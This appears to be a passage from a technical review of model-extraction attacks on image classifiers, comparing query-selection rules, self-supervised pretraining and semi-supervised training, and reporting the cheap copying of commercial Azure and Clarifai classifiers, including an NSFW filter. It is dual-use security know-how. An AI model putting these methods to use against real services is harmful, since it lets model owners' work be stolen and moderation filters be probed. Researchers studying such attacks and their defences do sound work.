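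The larger pool may be part of the reason. Each round in that experiment queried 2,700 images, or about the top 0.2% of the pool, while ActiveThief's rounds queried between 0.7% and 2.1%. If the most uncertain images are often unusual, a more extreme selection will contain more of them.

### Near-duplicates in one batch

The attacker computes entropy separately for each image, so a batch can contain many similar images. If the substitute can't confidently classify one photograph of a dog in a sledge harness, it probably can't classify 50 similar ones either, and they will all rank high. Once the target model has labelled one of them, querying the rest adds little information.

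The one-dimensional example shows how many queries this can waste. Suppose the attacker has to send ten queries at once. The ten most uncertain points all lie next to 0.5, so together they only halve the interval. Ten evenly spaced points would cut it to an eleventh of its length.

Smaller batches reduce the problem because the attacker retrains the substitute more often. When Pal and colleagues split a budget of 10,000 queries into 20 rounds instead of 10, the best fidelity on clothes rose from 73.51% to 78.84%. On CIFAR-10 it rose only from 64.20% to 64.23%.

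They also tried rules that spread out the queries. The k-centre rule measures the distance between two images by comparing the substitute's predicted probabilities for them. It picks the candidate farthest from its nearest queried image, adds it to the queried set, and repeats until the batch is full. The rule is unlikely to pick a near-duplicate of an image already in the batch, because the distance between them is almost zero. But it doesn't check whether an image is close to a class boundary.

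A third rule uses DeepFool, a method for making adversarial examples. For each candidate image, DeepFool estimates the smallest pixel change that would alter the substitute's top class. The attacker queries the unmodified images that need the least change. These images are close to a decision boundary, but this rule, like entropy, can select duplicates. Pal and colleagues therefore used DeepFool to make a shortlist and k-centre to pick a varied batch from it.

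The table gives the average gain in fidelity over random sampling, in percentage points, across the five budgets.

| Rule | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Road signs | Clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 7.7 |
| k-centre | 1.2 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| DeepFool | 1.2 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| DeepFool, then k-centre | 1.8 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 12.0 |

Both rules that spread out the queries beat entropy by more than 3 points on road signs and by 2 to 4 points on clothes. On CIFAR-10, no rule beat random sampling by more than a point on average. In experiments by Jindal and colleagues, k-centre with a single substitute also showed no clear advantage, scoring within about a point of random sampling on every target.

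### Unrelated images that look uncertain

High entropy can mean that an image lies between two of the target's classes, or that it belongs to none of them. A substitute for a road-sign recogniser might give the same probabilities, (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), to a muddy sign halfway between two speed limits and to a photograph of a teapot, so entropy would rank them equally. The target's answer for the muddy sign helps to place a boundary that real signs will fall near, while its answer for the teapot probably has little effect on fidelity for road signs.

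Random sampling from unmatched data also picks teapots, but without favouring them. It picks images that the substitute classifies clearly too, which at least help to establish what each class looks like. This may explain why entropy did worse than random sampling in *Army of Thieves*, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

Spreading out the queries doesn't solve this problem, because a varied batch can consist entirely of unrelated images. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) reports that access to data like the target's own matters more to the success of an extraction attack than the rule for choosing queries. The paper measured accuracy, not fidelity, but by either measure a selection rule can't find good queries in proxy data that contain none.

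### Confident mistakes

Entropy measures how uncertain the substitute is, not how likely it is to disagree with the target. Suppose the target calls huskies wolves when there is snow in the picture. A substitute that has seen huskies only on grass may give "husky" a probability of 0.98 for a husky in snow. The two models disagree, but the substitute's entropy is close to zero, so the attacker never queries the image.

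Training on few hard labels is likely to make the problem worse. A network turns its class scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, with an entropy of 0.83. If training multiplies all the scores by five, the top class gets 0.993 and the entropy drops to 0.04, although the classes stay in the same order. Once a substitute classifies every queried image correctly, training can reduce the loss further just by scaling up the scores. The substitute then also becomes more confident about other images, without any new evidence about them.

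Jindal and colleagues respond to this by training five substitutes on the same answers, each with a different architecture and all pretrained on ImageNet. One of their rules averages the five sets of probabilities and takes the entropy of the average. Suppose three models give "wolf" a probability of 1 and the other two give "husky" a probability of 1. Each model's own entropy is zero, but the average is (0.6, 0.4), which has an entropy of 0.67. Their other rule counts only each model's top class and takes the entropy of the vote shares, which is also 0.67 here. The rules differ when all five models give "wolf" 0.51 and "husky" 0.49. The entropy of the average is then close to 0.69, the maximum for two classes, but the entropy of the vote is zero because all five models choose "wolf".

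The table shows fidelity after 30,000 queries. The last two targets classify 256 kinds of object and 200 species of bird.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUBS-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.88% | 42.78% | 61.17% | 36.90% |
| Entropy (ActiveThief) | 75.26% | 40.80% | 56.28% | 32.05% |
| Averaged entropy, five models | 82.97% | 49.90% | 64.92% | 41.68% |
| Vote entropy, five models | 83.82% | 47.95% | 66.10% | 36.46% |
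| Averaged entropy with k-centre | 82.64% | 50.44% | 69.65% | 50.17% |

Averaging over five models beat ActiveThief's entropy rule by 8 to 10 points. It isn't clear how much of that gain comes from better queries, because the final prediction is a majority vote, and five models voting usually do better than one even when they learn from the same answers. The last row is easier to interpret, since it also uses five models. Adding k-centre raised fidelity by 8.5 points on birds and nearly 5 on Caltech-256 but made little difference on the two CIFAR targets. Redundant queries may reduce fidelity more when there are hundreds of classes to cover.

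An ensemble can still miss a mistake that all its members share. If none of the huskies in the training pictures were in snow, all five models may confidently misclassify a husky in snow.

*Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) uses the target's earlier answers to look for such mistakes. After a random first batch, each round of the attack narrows down the proxy data in three steps.

1. Keep the images with the highest entropy.
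2. Group these by how their entropy would change if the pixels changed slightly, and keep a varied subset drawn from all the groups.
3. Find the images already queried on which the substitute still fits the target's answers worst, and send the remaining candidates that lie closest to them.

The attacker can't measure whether the target and substitute disagree on an image before querying the target, so the last step selects images near earlier queries. If the target labelled a husky in snow "wolf" and the substitute still labels it "husky", the attack favours similar pictures. The first such picture must be selected some other way, however, and later ones must also pass the entropy step.

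The mathematical argument for Marich doesn't quite match its algorithm. As printed, the formula for choosing queries favours images on which the two models already agree, while the algorithm selects images on which they disagree. The evidence for Marich is therefore its experimental results, not this argument.

Karmakar and Basu compared it with random, entropy, margin and k-centre sampling, and with a rule that queries the images whose top class has the lowest probability. For a CIFAR-10 target with 91.82% accuracy, 8,429 ImageNet queries produced a substitute with 56.11% accuracy, compared with 40.66% for the best of the other rules. For a digit classifier copied with 6,317 pictures of handwritten letters, the substitute's accuracy was 86.83%, compared with 82.51%. The substitute's predicted probabilities were also closer to the target's, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence a quarter to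 a half as large as under the other rules. These are large gains at smaller budgets than ActiveThief's, but the CIFAR-10 substitute is still a poor copy of its target.

### Rare classes

When the proxy data don't match the target's task, the target may put most of the examples in a few classes. In an extreme case, Pal and colleagues sent random noise, and their digit classifier labelled most of it "6" while their CIFAR-10 classifier labelled most of it "frog". Photographs spread more evenly across the classes, but some classes may still hardly appear.

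Choosing queries by entropy does not correct this. If none of the answers so far is "wolf", training pushes the probability of "wolf" down on every image the attacker has queried, and probably on most others. The substitute's uncertainty is then almost entirely about which of the other classes is right. Hard labels worsen the problem because they never show when "wolf" was a close second.

Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, warn that when queries lack class variety, the substitute can learn the rare classes very poorly. They generate their queries instead of choosing them from a pool, and they train the generator to maximise the entropy of the average prediction over a batch. This entropy can be high even when every image in the batch has low entropy. If half the images are clearly huskies and half are clearly wolves, each image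 has an entropy near zero, but the average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which has the maximum entropy for two classes. Their attack on CIFAR-10 used 8 million queries, far beyond a small budget, but an attacker could apply the same measure to a batch chosen from real photographs.

The k-centre rule also encourages variety among the classes, because it measures distance between predictions. With three classes, the squared distance from a fully confident "husky" prediction, (1, 0, 0), is 2 to a fully confident "wolf", (0, 1, 0), but only 2/3 to a completely uncertain prediction. If the attacker has queried only clear huskies, the rule picks a clear wolf before an uncertain image. But it relies on the substitute's predictions, so it can't target a class that the substitute never predicts. SwiftThief, the later attack that pretrains with SimSiam, has its own rule for rare classes.

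### The first round

Pretraining alone probably doesn't let the attacker use entropy to pick informative first queries. The pretrained encoder already produces useful features, but entropy depends on class probabilities, which come from the head. Before the first query, the attacker has no answers with which to train the head, so its weights are still random. This conclusion is based on reasoning about how the head works, not on a measured result.

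Let *h* be an image's feature vector and $\mathbf{w}_k$ the head's weights for class *k*, and ignore the constants added to the scores. The score for class *k* is $\mathbf{w}_k\cdot h$. If the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the scores are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma\lVert h\rVert$, where $\lVert h\rVert$ is the length of the feature vector. When the scores are small, the expected entropy is approximately

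$$\ln K - \frac{K-1}{2K}\,\sigma^2\lVert h\rVert^2.$$

The image affects this only through the length of its feature vector, regardless of what it shows or which other images it resembles. Doubling the feature vector doubles every score, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, and the entropy falls from 0.83 to 0.44. On average, the rule therefore selects images with short feature vectors. The encoder may detect little of what it learned to detect in these images, but that would be as much a reason to avoid them as to query them.

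For a given set of random weights, the ranking also depends on the direction of the feature vector, but this effect is due to chance and would change with a new random draw. If the head's weights all start at zero, every image has an entropy of $\ln K$, so entropy cannot rank the images.

Choosing the first batch this way could even be worse than choosing it at random. A good encoder gives similar images similar features, so even a random head gives them similar scores. The top of the ranking is likely to contain groups of near-duplicates, while a random batch covers the proxy data more evenly. An attacker who wants to use the pretrained features at this stage could instead pick images that are spread out in feature space, which requires no head.

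ActiveThief, Marich and Army of Thieves all start with a random batch. Jindal and colleagues point out that the queries selected in the first few rounds are still poor, because a substitute trained on so few answers can't yet represent the target well. Pretraining should help, since a head on top of good features needs fewer answers before its uncertainty reflects the target's classes instead of its own random weights.

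## The combined attack and its measured results

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues combined the two parts in one attack, which pretrains the substitute's encoder on the attacker's unlabelled images and then uses the query budget on the images with the highest entropy. They call what the encoder learns from pretraining "prior knowledge" and the target's outputs "posterior knowledge". They argue that earlier attacks relied mainly on the outputs, and so either needed a large number of queries or overfitted to the few outputs they had.

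They describe their attack as the first extraction attack based on prior knowledge, which is true only in a narrow sense. Knockoff Nets had already started from a network that others had trained on labelled photographs. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) describes an attack that also learned from unlabelled images. It rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained a second head on the substitute to identify the angle. This task needs no answers from the target, so the attacker could train on images they had never queried.

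The target in that experiment was an ImageNet classifier trained on a billion Instagram images, and the attacker queried it with about 130,000 photographs. Adding the rotation task raised fidelity from 86.36% to 88.16% for a large substitute and from 84.18% to 84.73% for a smaller one. These figures use a more lenient measure than ordinary fidelity, which considers the five most likely classes. The 2023 attack instead does the self-supervised training before any queries and uses the result to choose what to query.

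### The algorithm

The attacker chooses a batch size *b* and proceeds as follows.

1. Pretrain an encoder $E_0$ on the proxy images, using a plain autoencoder, a denoising autoencoder, SimCLR or MoCo.
2. Attach a new head with one output for each of the target's classes.
3. Run this substitute on the proxy images, compute the entropy of each prediction, and send the *b* new images with the highest entropy to the target.
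4. Add the answers to those from earlier rounds. Then go back to $E_0$, attach a new head and train the combined network on all the answers so far.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the query budget runs out.

If $Q_r$ is the batch that the attacker sends in round *r*, and $S_r$ is the set of all answers after that round, step 4 amounts to

$$S_r = S_{r-1} \cup \{(x, f(x)) : x \in Q_r\}, \qquad \hat f_r = \mathrm{Train}(E_0, S_r).$$

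In the second equation, each round starts training from $E_0$ rather than from the previous round's encoder. Suppose the budget is 1,000 queries in five batches of 200. The attacker trains five substitutes, on 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 answers, and keeps only the last. This takes about three times as much computing as training once on all 1,000, but no extra queries.

Restarting keeps the early answers from having too much influence. If the substitute trains for a long time on the first 200 answers, its encoder adapts to those images, and training on later answers would have to undo some of that adaptation. With a restart, the earlier substitutes affect the final one only through the images they selected.

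The first selection is the weakest because the head's weights are still random. This matters more when the batch is a larger share of the query budget. A batch of 200 is a fifth of a budget of 1,000 queries but a twentieth of a budget of 4,000.

According to the survey by Oliynyk and colleagues, the attacker receives soft labels. This makes extraction easier than in ActiveThief's main experiments, where the target returned only its top class.

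### Tests on the researchers' own targets

Zhao and colleagues first attacked models they had trained themselves. The targets were VGG-13 networks, an older 13-layer design, and the substitute was a ResNet-50, so the attack did not benefit from a shared architecture. One target classified images from CIFAR-10, and another classified images from STL-10, which also has ten classes but uses somewhat larger photographs and includes unlabelled images for self-supervised learning.

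| Target | Queries | Attack | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | Random sampling | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | Autoencoders (two kinds) | 38.2% and 38.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | SimCLR | 63.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | MoCo | 71.8% |
| STL-10 | 4,000 | Random sampling | 41.3% |
| STL-10 | 4,000 | MoCo | 81.9% |

Pretraining the substitute with MoCo roughly doubled its fidelity to both targets. The share of test images on which the substitute agreed with the target rose from 35.4% to 71.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.3% to 81.9% on STL-10.

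The two autoencoders gained less than 3 points. They used the same entropy rule as SimCLR and MoCo, so the large differences between the four must come from the pretraining, either because the features themselves were better or because they led to better queries. The autoencoders' small gains fit Balestriero and LeCun's finding that reconstruction favours pixel detail. Also, 2,048 features barely compress a CIFAR-10 image.

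Random sampling differs from the MoCo attack in more than one respect, and the paper has no experiment that adds pretraining and high-entropy querying one at a time.

### How strong the baseline was

Random sampling probably did worse on CIFAR-10 than it could have, which makes the 36-point gain over it less impressive. The 2019 paper that used the rotation task also reports copying a CIFAR-10 classifier by ordinary training on the target's answers, without pretraining or a rule for choosing queries. With 1,000 queries, the copy reached 73.96% fidelity, slightly more than MoCo reached in 2023. With 250 queries, it reached 53.61%, 18 points more than the 2023 random baseline reached with 1,000.

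The two experiments are not exactly comparable, because the 2019 attacker took queries from the target's own training images, the most favourable proxy data there are, and attacked a different network. But the 39-point gap between two plain baselines with the same number of queries is large, and some of it may come from how the researchers trained their substitutes. A ResNet-50 with random initial weights is a poor choice for learning from 1,000 tiny images. An attacker without pretraining would do better with a smaller network, or one designed for images of that size.

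The same 2019 experiments included a stronger competitor, MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that also uses unlabelled images and trains on them together with labelled ones. The substitute guesses labels for images the attacker has not queried, then trains on those guesses along with the target's answers. MixMatch also blends pairs of images and their labels, which encourages predictions to change gradually from one image to another.

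| CIFAR-10 attack | Queries | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling (2023) | 1,000 | 35.4% |
| MoCo with entropy (2023) | 1,000 | 71.8% |
| Ordinary training (2019) | 250 | 53.61% |
| Ordinary training (2019) | 1,000 | 73.96% |
| Ordinary training (2019) | 4,000 | 87.37% |
| MixMatch (2019) | 250 | 88.79% |
| MixMatch (2019) | 1,000 | 91.39% |
| MixMatch (2019) | 4,000 | 93.99% |

MixMatch did better with 250 queries than ordinary training with 4,000, so in this setting unlabelled images reduced the number of queries at least sixteenfold. This supports the general idea behind the 2023 attack. It also suggests that pretraining may not be the best way to use unlabelled images, since MixMatch uses them throughout training and can take the target's answers into account. An attacker could also pretrain the substitute and then train it with MixMatch.

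InverseNet, an earlier attack from 2021 that tries to reconstruct the target's training data, did less well. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites its fidelity on CIFAR-10 as 45% with 1,000 queries and 70% with 5,000, even with soft labels. By comparison, 71.8% with 1,000 queries is good. Published figures for the same dataset and budget range from 35% to 91%, and most of that range is unrelated to entropy sampling.

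### Four commercial services

Zhao and colleagues also copied four image classifiers through paid interfaces on Microsoft's Azure platform and on Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition. One classifier recognised traffic signs and another flowers. For these two, the researchers used public datasets with 43 kinds of German road sign and 17 kinds of flower. The other two classifiers, a general moderation model and a "not safe for work" (NSFW) filter with only two classes, checked pictures for unsuitable content.

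In the paper's main result, a substitute for the NSFW filter agreed with the service on 95.1% of test images after 1,800 queries, which cost $2.16. The 95.1% figure appears in the abstract and text but not in the corresponding results table.

The price works out at $1.20 per 1,000 queries, so 4,000 queries would cost $4.80 and 10,000, more than any of these experiments used, would cost $12. The fees are therefore a small part of the attack's cost. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that the price of queries excludes the cost of training the substitute and finding a suitable architecture and settings. For this attack, that includes pretraining an encoder, and trying several methods if the attacker doesn't know which will work.

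Choosing between methods can use up queries as well. An attacker who wants to know whether MoCo or SimCLR has produced the better copy needs some of the target's answers for testing. With 500 test images, a measured fidelity of 95% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{500}} \approx 0.01,$$

or about one percentage point. That is accurate enough to tell 95% from 90%. The 500 answers would cost only 60 cents, but they would use up more than a quarter of a budget of 1,800.

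The attacker's images also resembled the target's task more closely for some services than for others. In the classification by Oliynyk and colleagues, the paper is one of very few whose experiments cover all three kinds of proxy data, from original to unrelated. This range is a strength, but it means that differences between the results can come from the data as well as from the task.

### Reading the percentages

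The same fidelity can mean different things on different tasks, because two models sometimes agree by chance. On a two-class test with equal numbers of images in each class, a substitute that guesses at random or always gives the same answer agrees with the target about 50% of the time. With ten equally common classes, the figure is 10%.

One way to compare tasks is to ask how far a substitute has come from chance towards perfect agreement. If *F* is its fidelity and *c* is the fidelity of guessing, the fraction is

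$$\frac{F-c}{1-c}.$$

For the NSFW filter this gives $(0.951-0.5)/(1-0.5) = 0.90$, if the filter outputs its two labels about equally often. For MoCo on STL-10 it gives $(0.819-0.1)/(1-0.1) = 0.80$, and for MoCo on CIFAR-10 it gives 0.69. The copy of the filter is still the best of the three, but its lead over the STL-10 copy shrinks from 13 points to 10.

The correction makes more difference to the baseline. Random sampling on the NSFW filter had a fidelity of about 50%, which corrects to roughly zero, so that substitute had learned almost nothing from the answers it trained on. The size of the attack's lead over it therefore gives little idea of how much the attack would improve on a substitute that worked.

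The very poor result of random sampling is also surprising. Liang and colleagues copied commercial services that recognise facial expressions, using random queries and substitutes with random initial weights. With only 256 queries, their copy of Microsoft's service agreed with the original on 68.94% of test images in a seven-class task. Their proxy images came from the same dataset as the test images, which helps, and some expressions were probably more common than others, which raises chance agreement. Even so, telling explicit pictures from ordinary ones is not obviously harder than telling seven expressions apart. The training of the NSFW baseline may have gone wrong, for example because the learning rate led the substitute to predict a single class.

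Fidelity also has an upper limit. The 2019 paper describes retraining a classifier for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) on the same training images as the original. When the new model started from different random weights and saw the images in a different order, the two models agreed on 93.4% of test images. When both started from the same weights and saw the images in the same order, agreement rose only to 93.7%, because tiny differences in the processor's arithmetic made training diverge. The limit varies with the task, and MixMatch reached 93.99% fidelity on CIFAR-10 and 97.61% on house numbers. But a substitute with 90% fidelity may already be close to the best that training on the target's answers can produce.

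### Where the attack gained little or lost

On traffic signs with 4,000 queries, MoCo reached 47.2% fidelity, compared with 41.8% for random sampling. This 5.4-point gain is much smaller than the 41-point gain on STL-10, and the copy still disagrees with the target on more than half of the signs. With 1,000 queries, SimCLR and the plain autoencoder both did worse than random sampling. On content moderation, MoCo did worse than random sampling at the two larger budgets.

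These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the design "eliminates generalizability errors and overfitting problems", because a substitute with 47.2% fidelity generalises badly, whatever the cause.

Pretraining normally gives less of an advantage as the query budget grows, and SimCLR's advantage on ImageNet also shrank when more labels were available. With more answers to train on, a substitute without pretraining learns much of what pretraining would have given it. This explains why MoCo's lead would shrink, but not why MoCo would fall behind.

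A deficit means that some part of the combined attack made the result worse. The pretrained encoder may have discarded information that the moderation model uses. For example, colour distortion may have made the encoder less sensitive to skin tones or the colour of blood. Or the entropy rule may have picked too many unrelated images. For traffic signs, the mirror-image problem is another possible cause. The results are consistent with all of these explanations.

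Other work has also found that methods which succeed in the laboratory gain less against commercial services. MixMatch had raised fidelity on CIFAR-10 by 35 points at 250 queries. When Liang and colleagues tried it on the services that recognise expressions, using 256 queries for each, it raised fidelity by only 1 to 2 points on Microsoft's, depending on the dataset, and by 8 points on Amazon's. This may be partly because they paired each batch of queried images with an unlabelled batch of the same size, while the 2019 attacker could learn from a whole training set of 50,000 images.

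Liang and colleagues also tested k-centre, the selection rule from ActiveThief that spreads out the queries. On one dataset it did worse than random sampling at every budget below the full dataset. On another it did slightly worse with about 1,000 or 2,000 queries and less than a point better with more. They suggest that by the time the substitute is good enough to choose well, the attacker has used most of the budget. Pretraining should ease this problem, but they did not combine it with k-centre.

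### Chance variation between runs

Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs and no error bars. Training a substitute involves random choices, such as the head's initial weights and the order of the images, so a second run would give a somewhat different fidelity. In this attack, differences between runs can also grow each round, because a slightly different substitute selects different images.

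The margins that Liang and colleagues print beside each result in other experiments give an idea of how much variation to expect. Most were below 2 percentage points for random sampling, MixMatch and k-centre at budgets of about 250 to 2,000 queries, but a few random-sampling results in another comparison had margins above 3 points.

Gains of 36 and 41 points are far too large to come from variation between runs. The difference between 38.2% and 38.1% for the two autoencoders is meaningless, and their gain of about 3 points over random sampling could be chance. MoCo's 5.4-point gain on traffic signs is probably real, but one run of each attack is not enough to be confident. Where a pretrained substitute scored only slightly below random sampling, a second run might have reversed the order.

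The paper also gives no accuracies for the targets, so it is unclear how many errors the substitutes had to reproduce.

### Comparison with earlier attacks

Zhao and colleagues also compared their attack with five earlier ones. The most informative comparison is with ActiveThief's uncertainty rule, because it also queries the images with the highest entropy but has no self-supervised pretraining. *MeaeQ* (2023), a paper on copying text classifiers, describes the rule the same way and uses it as a baseline. If both attacks use the same substitute, proxy images and training procedure, any difference in their results measures what pretraining adds.

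Few comparisons between attacks are so well controlled. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that two attacks can be meaningfully compared only if both attackers start with the same knowledge, including the kind of proxy data, the type of answer and whether they know the target's architecture. When they sorted 47 papers by these criteria, the largest comparable group contained at most 11. They consider whether the substitute was pretrained to be part of the attacker's knowledge, but left it out of the criteria because so many papers don't report it. This is the most important condition to match when comparing attacks whose main novelty is pretraining.

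CloudLeak, an attack that Yu and colleagues published in 2020, queries services with adversarial examples made with the substitute, which lie close to the substitute's class boundaries. Liang and colleagues cite its results on traffic signs, flowers and NSFW images, which were all above 82% fidelity, whereas MoCo reached 47.2% on traffic signs. But in at least one CloudLeak experiment, on facial expressions, the test images were synthetic. CloudLeak reported 81% fidelity in that experiment. When Liang and colleagues tried to reproduce it with real test images and a substitute that had no pretraining, they measured 74%. Changing the test images and the starting network can therefore lower an attack's measured fidelity by more than MoCo gained over random sampling on traffic signs.

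Zhao and colleagues also report that adversarial examples made with their substitutes fool the target more often than those made with other attacks' substitutes. They made the examples with the standard fast gradient sign method, using pixel changes from 0.03 to 0.24. Oliynyk and colleagues warn against comparing such scores between papers, because larger changes make any model easier to fool and the sizes vary between papers.

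## Overfitting when answers are few

Zhao and colleagues built their attack to deal with overfitting. In the abstract they write that the design "eliminates" the problem, but in the introduction they aim only to "alleviate" it. To test either claim, a researcher has to measure the gap between fidelity on queried images and on new images, with and without pretraining. Pretraining should shrink the gap if it alleviates overfitting, and bring it to about zero if it eliminates overfitting.

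The paper reports fidelity only on test images, so the gap between training and test fidelity can't be calculated. Zhao and colleagues infer that their attack overfits less because it scores higher on the test images, but a low test score can also come from underfitting, which is a failure to fit even the training examples. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 queries, their best substitute reached 71.8%, and random sampling without pretraining reached 35.4%. If both substitutes matched all 1,000 answers, the gaps were 28 and 65 points, so pretraining more than halved the overfitting but left a lot of it. But the substitute without pretraining may have underfitted. If it matched only 40% of its training answers, its gap was 5 points, and the pretrained substitute overfitted more despite being a much better copy.

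Entropy-based sampling makes the gap harder to interpret, because the queried images are more difficult than the test images. One solution is to pick a random part of each queried batch and keep it out of training. If $F_q$, $F_h$ and $F_t$ are the fidelities on the queried images used in training, the held-back images and the test images, then

$$F_q - F_t = (F_q - F_h) + (F_h - F_t).$$

The first bracket measures overfitting, since the same rule chose both sets of images. The second measures how much easier or harder the chosen images are than the test images. For example, if fidelity is 100% on the training queries, 60% on the held-back queries and 72% on the test images, the overall gap of 28 points is 40 points of overfitting minus 12 points for the difficulty of the queries. Held-back answers would use up an attacker's query budget, but researchers attacking their own target can label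 as many images as they like.

### Genç's experiments with SimCLR

Genç's doctoral thesis, *Improving Low-Budget Semi-Supervised Approaches for Model Extraction Attacks* (2024), has more detailed results for small budgets. The target models classified CIFAR-10 with 94.4% accuracy and house numbers (SVHN) with 94.9%, and returned hard labels. Genç pretrained a ResNet-50 encoder with SimCLR, added a head and fine-tuned the whole network on the target's answers. Genç chose the queries with a graph-cut rule, which selects images that represent the pool well without duplicating each other, so the thesis does not test entropy-based sampling.

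The table gives accuracy on test images. The last column adds pseudo-labels, which the substitute assigns to images the attacker has not queried.

| Dataset | Queries | No pretraining | Pretrained | Pretrained, with pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 48.8% | 85.0% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 69.0% | 88.9% | 90.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 73.1% | 89.6% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 83.9% | 91.0% | 91.9% |
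| SVHN | 1,000 | 70.9% | 74.8% | 80.3% |
| SVHN | 2,000 | 78.6% | 76.1% | 82.1% |
| SVHN | 4,000 | 84.0% | 87.1% | 90.3% |

Pretraining added 36 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 250 queries and 7 points with 4,000. The thesis doesn't report fidelity, but we can bound it using the target's and substitute's accuracies, *a* and *b*. The lowest possible fidelity is again $a+b-1$, and the highest is $1-|a-b|$. If the target is 94.4% accurate on these test images, fidelity with 250 queries was between 79% and 91% for the pretrained substitute and between 43% and 54% for the one without pretraining. Pretraining therefore raised fidelity by at least 25 points.

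These figures may overstate the benefit of pretraining, because Genç pretrained the encoder on all of CIFAR-10, including the 6,000 images later used for testing. SimCLR didn't use their labels, but it did train the encoder to tell those images apart, so they weren't new to it as an ordinary user's pictures would be. The effect is probably small, since the other 54,000 images come from the same collection. Genç could easily have checked by leaving the test images out of pretraining.

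The results on house numbers (SVHN) are much weaker. With 2,000 queries, the pretrained substitute was 2.5 points less accurate than the one without pretraining, even though its encoder had again seen the test images. SimCLR's augmentations may be poorly suited to digits. Many SVHN pictures show parts of neighbouring digits, so two crops of one picture can contain different numbers. Chance may also have played a part, because the pretrained substitute gained only 1 point between 1,000 and 2,000 queries but 11 between 2,000 and 4,000, which looks like a bad run at 2,000. The thesis gives no measure of spread.

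Genç also varied the head and compared freezing the encoder with fine-tuning it. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Queries | Encoder | Linear head | Three-layer head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Frozen | 82.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | Fine-tuned | 85.0% | 83.7% |
| 4,000 | Frozen | 87.2% | 87.7% |
| 4,000 | Fine-tuned | 91.0% | 91.0% |

With 250 queries, the linear head did slightly better than the larger one. Genç attributes this to overfitting, since a larger head has more parameters and so more ways to fit a few answers. But fine-tuning the encoder beat freezing it by 3 points, even though fine-tuning adjusts more than 23 million encoder parameters to fit the same 250 answers and, by the same argument, should have done much worse.

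The number of adjustable parameters therefore doesn't predict how well a substitute generalises, and the starting point probably matters more. A pretrained encoder needs only small changes to fit 250 answers, so fine-tuning leaves most of its features intact, while a new head starts from random weights. Freezing may also have caused some underfitting, if no linear head could separate the target's classes using the original features. Fidelity on the 250 queried images would help distinguish these explanations, but the thesis doesn't report it.

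### When uncertain images make a poor training set

Even if pretraining reduces overfitting, entropy-based sampling can work against it. Zhao and colleagues mention that random sampling has the advantage of drawing queries from the same distribution as the proxy data. If the proxy data resemble the test images, so do the queries. Their own attack gives up this advantage by deliberately choosing high-entropy images, which have a different distribution.

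Suppose 90% of the images in a pool are clear and 10% are doubtful, and the test images have the same mix. A substitute trained on random queries might agree with the target on 97% of the clear images and 55% of the doubtful ones. One trained only on doubtful images might manage 90% and 75%. The overall fidelities are

$$0.9 \times 0.97 + 0.1 \times 0.55 \approx 0.93, \qquad 0.9 \times 0.90 + 0.1 \times 0.75 \approx 0.89.$$

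The second substitute gained 20 points on images similar to those queried but lost 7 points on the rest. It was worse overall because the rest make up most of the images. These numbers are invented, and a good pretrained encoder would probably classify most clear images correctly after very few answers, which would make the loss smaller.

Statisticians often correct a biased sample by giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of example. This doesn't work if the selection rule takes only the most uncertain images, because clear images are never selected and weighting can't replace missing examples. ActiveThief's random first batch avoids the worst of this problem, but the attack by Zhao and colleagues has no such safeguard.

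Hard labels cause a second problem near class boundaries, where they can depend on chance. Suppose the target gives an image a probability of 0.51 for "wolf" and 0.49 for "husky". The hard label is "wolf", but retraining the target with a different random start could easily have made it "husky". *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* reports that retrained Fashion-MNIST classifiers agreed on 93.4% of ordinary test images but only 67.1% of adversarial examples, which are images altered to cross a class boundary. Agreement was easiest on images typical of their class.

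The attacker wants to copy the target, so "wolf" is the right answer for this image even if it came about by chance. But the label is little guide to how the target classifies similar images, and a substitute that changes its decision boundary to fit it may get those images wrong. With the usual cross-entropy loss, training raises the score for "wolf" in proportion to the difference between the label and the substitute's prediction. If the substitute already predicts 0.51, that difference is $1-0.51=0.49$ for a hard label of 1 and zero for a soft label of 0.51. Soft labels therefore remove much of this problem, so the attack by Zhao and colleagues, which receives them, is less exposed than hard-label attacks such as ActiveThief's.

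### Using unlabelled images during training

Augmenting the queried images can reduce overfitting without further queries, since a cropped photo of a husky can keep the target's answer for the original. Liang and colleagues tried augmentation against three commercial services that recognise facial expressions. It raised fidelity in nine of eleven comparisons, by up to 4.1 points, and lowered it by about a point in the other two.

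Semi-supervised methods such as MixMatch, which *MixMatch* (2019) introduced for ordinary classification, go further and also train on unqueried images. *Pareto-Secure Machine Learning (PSML)* (2023) describes each training step in an extraction attack:

1. Take a batch of queried images and an equally large batch of unqueried ones. Augment every image, making several versions of each unqueried one.
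2. Average the substitute's predictions over the versions of each unqueried image, and sharpen the average to get a guessed label.
3. Blend pairs of images from the two batches, and blend their labels in the same proportions.
4. Train on the blended images, with one loss term for the queried batch and another for the unqueried batch.

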